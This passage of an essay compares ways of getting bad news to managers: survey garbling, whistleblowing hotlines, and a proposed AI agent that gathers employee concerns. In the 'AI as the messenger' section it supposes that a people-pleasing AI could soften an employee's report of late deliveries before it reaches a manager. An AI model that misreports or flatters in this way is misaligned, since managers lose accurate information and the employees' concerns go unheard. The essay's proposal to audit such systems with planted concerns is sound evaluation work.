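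An older method has respondents add the noise themselves, for example by secretly rolling a die and having to say "yes" on certain numbers. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that this can't help where people fear retaliation. A frightened employee can ignore the die and say "no", and once enough people do that, every "yes" looks like a real complaint again. Their laboratory experiments confirmed that hard garbling gets more information than asking directly.

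The warehouse manager could use hard garbling too. Suppose ten people know about the plan. The manager asks each of them whether March is realistic, using software that sets exactly two answers to "no". If seven answers come back as "no", at least five people really doubt the date, but the manager can't tell who they are. Boudreau and colleagues recommend fixing the number of automatic answers like this because it makes the estimate more precise, though it protects people less if the answers leak.

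The manager still wouldn't learn why anyone doubts March. The method is good at revealing that a problem exists, but somebody has to come forward with the delivery records. It also limits what a company can do about an individual, since it would be unfair to dismiss a supervisor over a complaint that the software probably generated. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that supervisors had threatened at least one worker in 72% of the teams in their sample, so dismissing every offender was hardly practical. They measured reporting but didn't measure whether the company acted on it.

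Hotlines let employees give details. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Their 2018 article for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, was based on an earlier draft and reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

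This is some of the best evidence that speaking up improves later outcomes, and it covers a longer period than the experiments. But it is only a correlation. Better-governed companies used their hotlines more, and good governance could prevent lawsuits on its own. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines. The real effect could also be larger, because companies with more misconduct should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide a benefit.

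Employees use hotlines mainly to report wrongdoing. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and employees seem unlikely to call an ethics line about a problem like slow shelving.

Some hotlines don't work. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four made-up concerns to each of nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had a fault that made reporting harder, such as a disconnected number or an email address that rejected messages, and about 10% didn't reply in reasonable time. Companies also don't always act on the reports they receive. Soltes recounts that the bank Wells Fargo received numerous hotline reports about staff opening fraudulent customer accounts, and that its officers did nothing about them. He also cites official figures showing that 83% of people who took allegations to the American securities regulator's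 hotline had already raised them inside their company, evidently without getting a satisfactory response.

### AI as the messenger

An AI system could collect employees' concerns and pass them up the hierarchy without risking a pay rise. Tamme and Levin have proposed a trial of this at a consulting firm. They were due to present the proposal at a conference in October 2026 and have no results yet. For three to six months, about 2,000 consultants would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent, support from a human coach using surveys, or neither. The researchers expect that the AI may gather more useful information but leave people feeling less heard.

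The first prediction seems reasonable. The firm already surveys its consultants every week, and in a sample month only about 19% of the surveys contained any written comment, so an agent that asked follow-up questions is unlikely to do much worse. It is less clear whether employees would trust it. Tamme and Levin note that employees may see it as surveillance, and the Bangladeshi workers did not report significantly more when the survey left out their team's name.

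Tamme and Levin plan to count suggestions and track which ones the firm adopts. They don't plan to measure whether the AI's account matches what employees told it, although this is where an agreeable system could do the most harm. The subordinate might say that the last three deliveries took twelve weeks each. If the system has learned to please its reader and has information that the manager is proud of the plan, it might report that "the team suggests keeping an eye on supplier timelines". Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. But models do judge people more gently when addressing them directly, so they probably sometimes soften messages for the recipient.

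A softened message might still be better than what gets through now. If five layers of managers each pass on 80% of bad news, only about a third of it reaches the top, so an AI that reported directly to the top and passed on 60% would be a large improvement. But if the AI replaced every other route, whatever it tended to leave out would go unreported across the whole company.

The company could at least test the AI the way Soltes tested hotlines, by submitting invented concerns. It could plant 100 known problems and count how many reach the manager intact. It could also keep the manager's opinions out of the AI's instructions, or attach employees' own words to each summary, though the manager might then recognize who wrote them.

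### Which is easier to correct?

| | AI assistant | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make the change? | The developer, and users to some extent | Senior managers, but each boss has to go along with it |
| How fast does it spread? | To every user within days | Team by team |
| Can anyone test it before use? | Yes, repeatedly and on identical copies | Only by trying it on some of the staff |
| Does it last? | Usually until the next model | Often unknown, and one bad reaction can undo it |
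| What does it cost? | A lot to develop, then little per user | Little for emails, more for managers' time and continued restraint |
| Who gains from leaving things alone? | A developer whose customers enjoy agreement | Bosses who enjoy agreement and the employees they favour |

Assistants may be easier to correct because developers have far more tools than managers do. Developers can retrain a model, test it on thousands of conversations, and restore the old version if the new one is worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A manager can't return an employee to an earlier state, or ask her the same question 200 times to see whether her answer depends on who is listening. The Sandoz study needed hundreds of teams and six weeks to detect an improvement of 1.7 points, and the researchers had only survey answers to go on.

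These tools work best on faults that developers have already identified, and they can make a model ignore users who are right. Organizations can overcorrect too. Stubben and Welch mention the worry that underperforming employees will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. But a manager who receives a weak complaint can ask the employee about it, and the company doesn't usually have to retrain everyone else.

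People may be easier to correct because they can take responsibility. If the subordinate hides the late deliveries and the warehouse opens half empty, the manager can ask her why, tell her never to do it again and expect her to remember. She will probably understand that she should report late forklifts too. A user who tells off an assistant may get an apology, then find the same fault in the next conversation unless the product has stored a note about it. Even a stored note doesn't help the assistant's other users. The threat of dismissal also influences colleagues who have done nothing wrong, whereas a model has no job to lose. The people who can be held responsible for its behaviour work for the developer, and few users will ever speak to them.

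This advantage depends on what the rebuke is for. Employees who get into trouble for hiding a problem learn to report the next one, but they also learn to hide problems, perhaps just as quickly, if they get into trouble for reporting them. Career concerns make people responsive to criticism, but they are also a large part of why people keep quiet.

A developer's task looks easier than a company's when somebody has noticed the fault and can measure it. The developer has one model to change, while a company with 500 managers has to persuade 500 people to tolerate criticism, including some who prefer not to hear any. The developer's advantage seems smaller for faults that nobody has thought to test, because an experienced employee might apply a general instruction to be frank more sensibly than a model would. No study appears to have compared the results of equal efforts to correct models and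 organizations.

The answer also depends on who is asking. The warehouse manager can't retrain ChatGPT and can only rephrase questions, change its instructions or switch to another product. But the manager can immediately start thanking the subordinate when she brings bad news.
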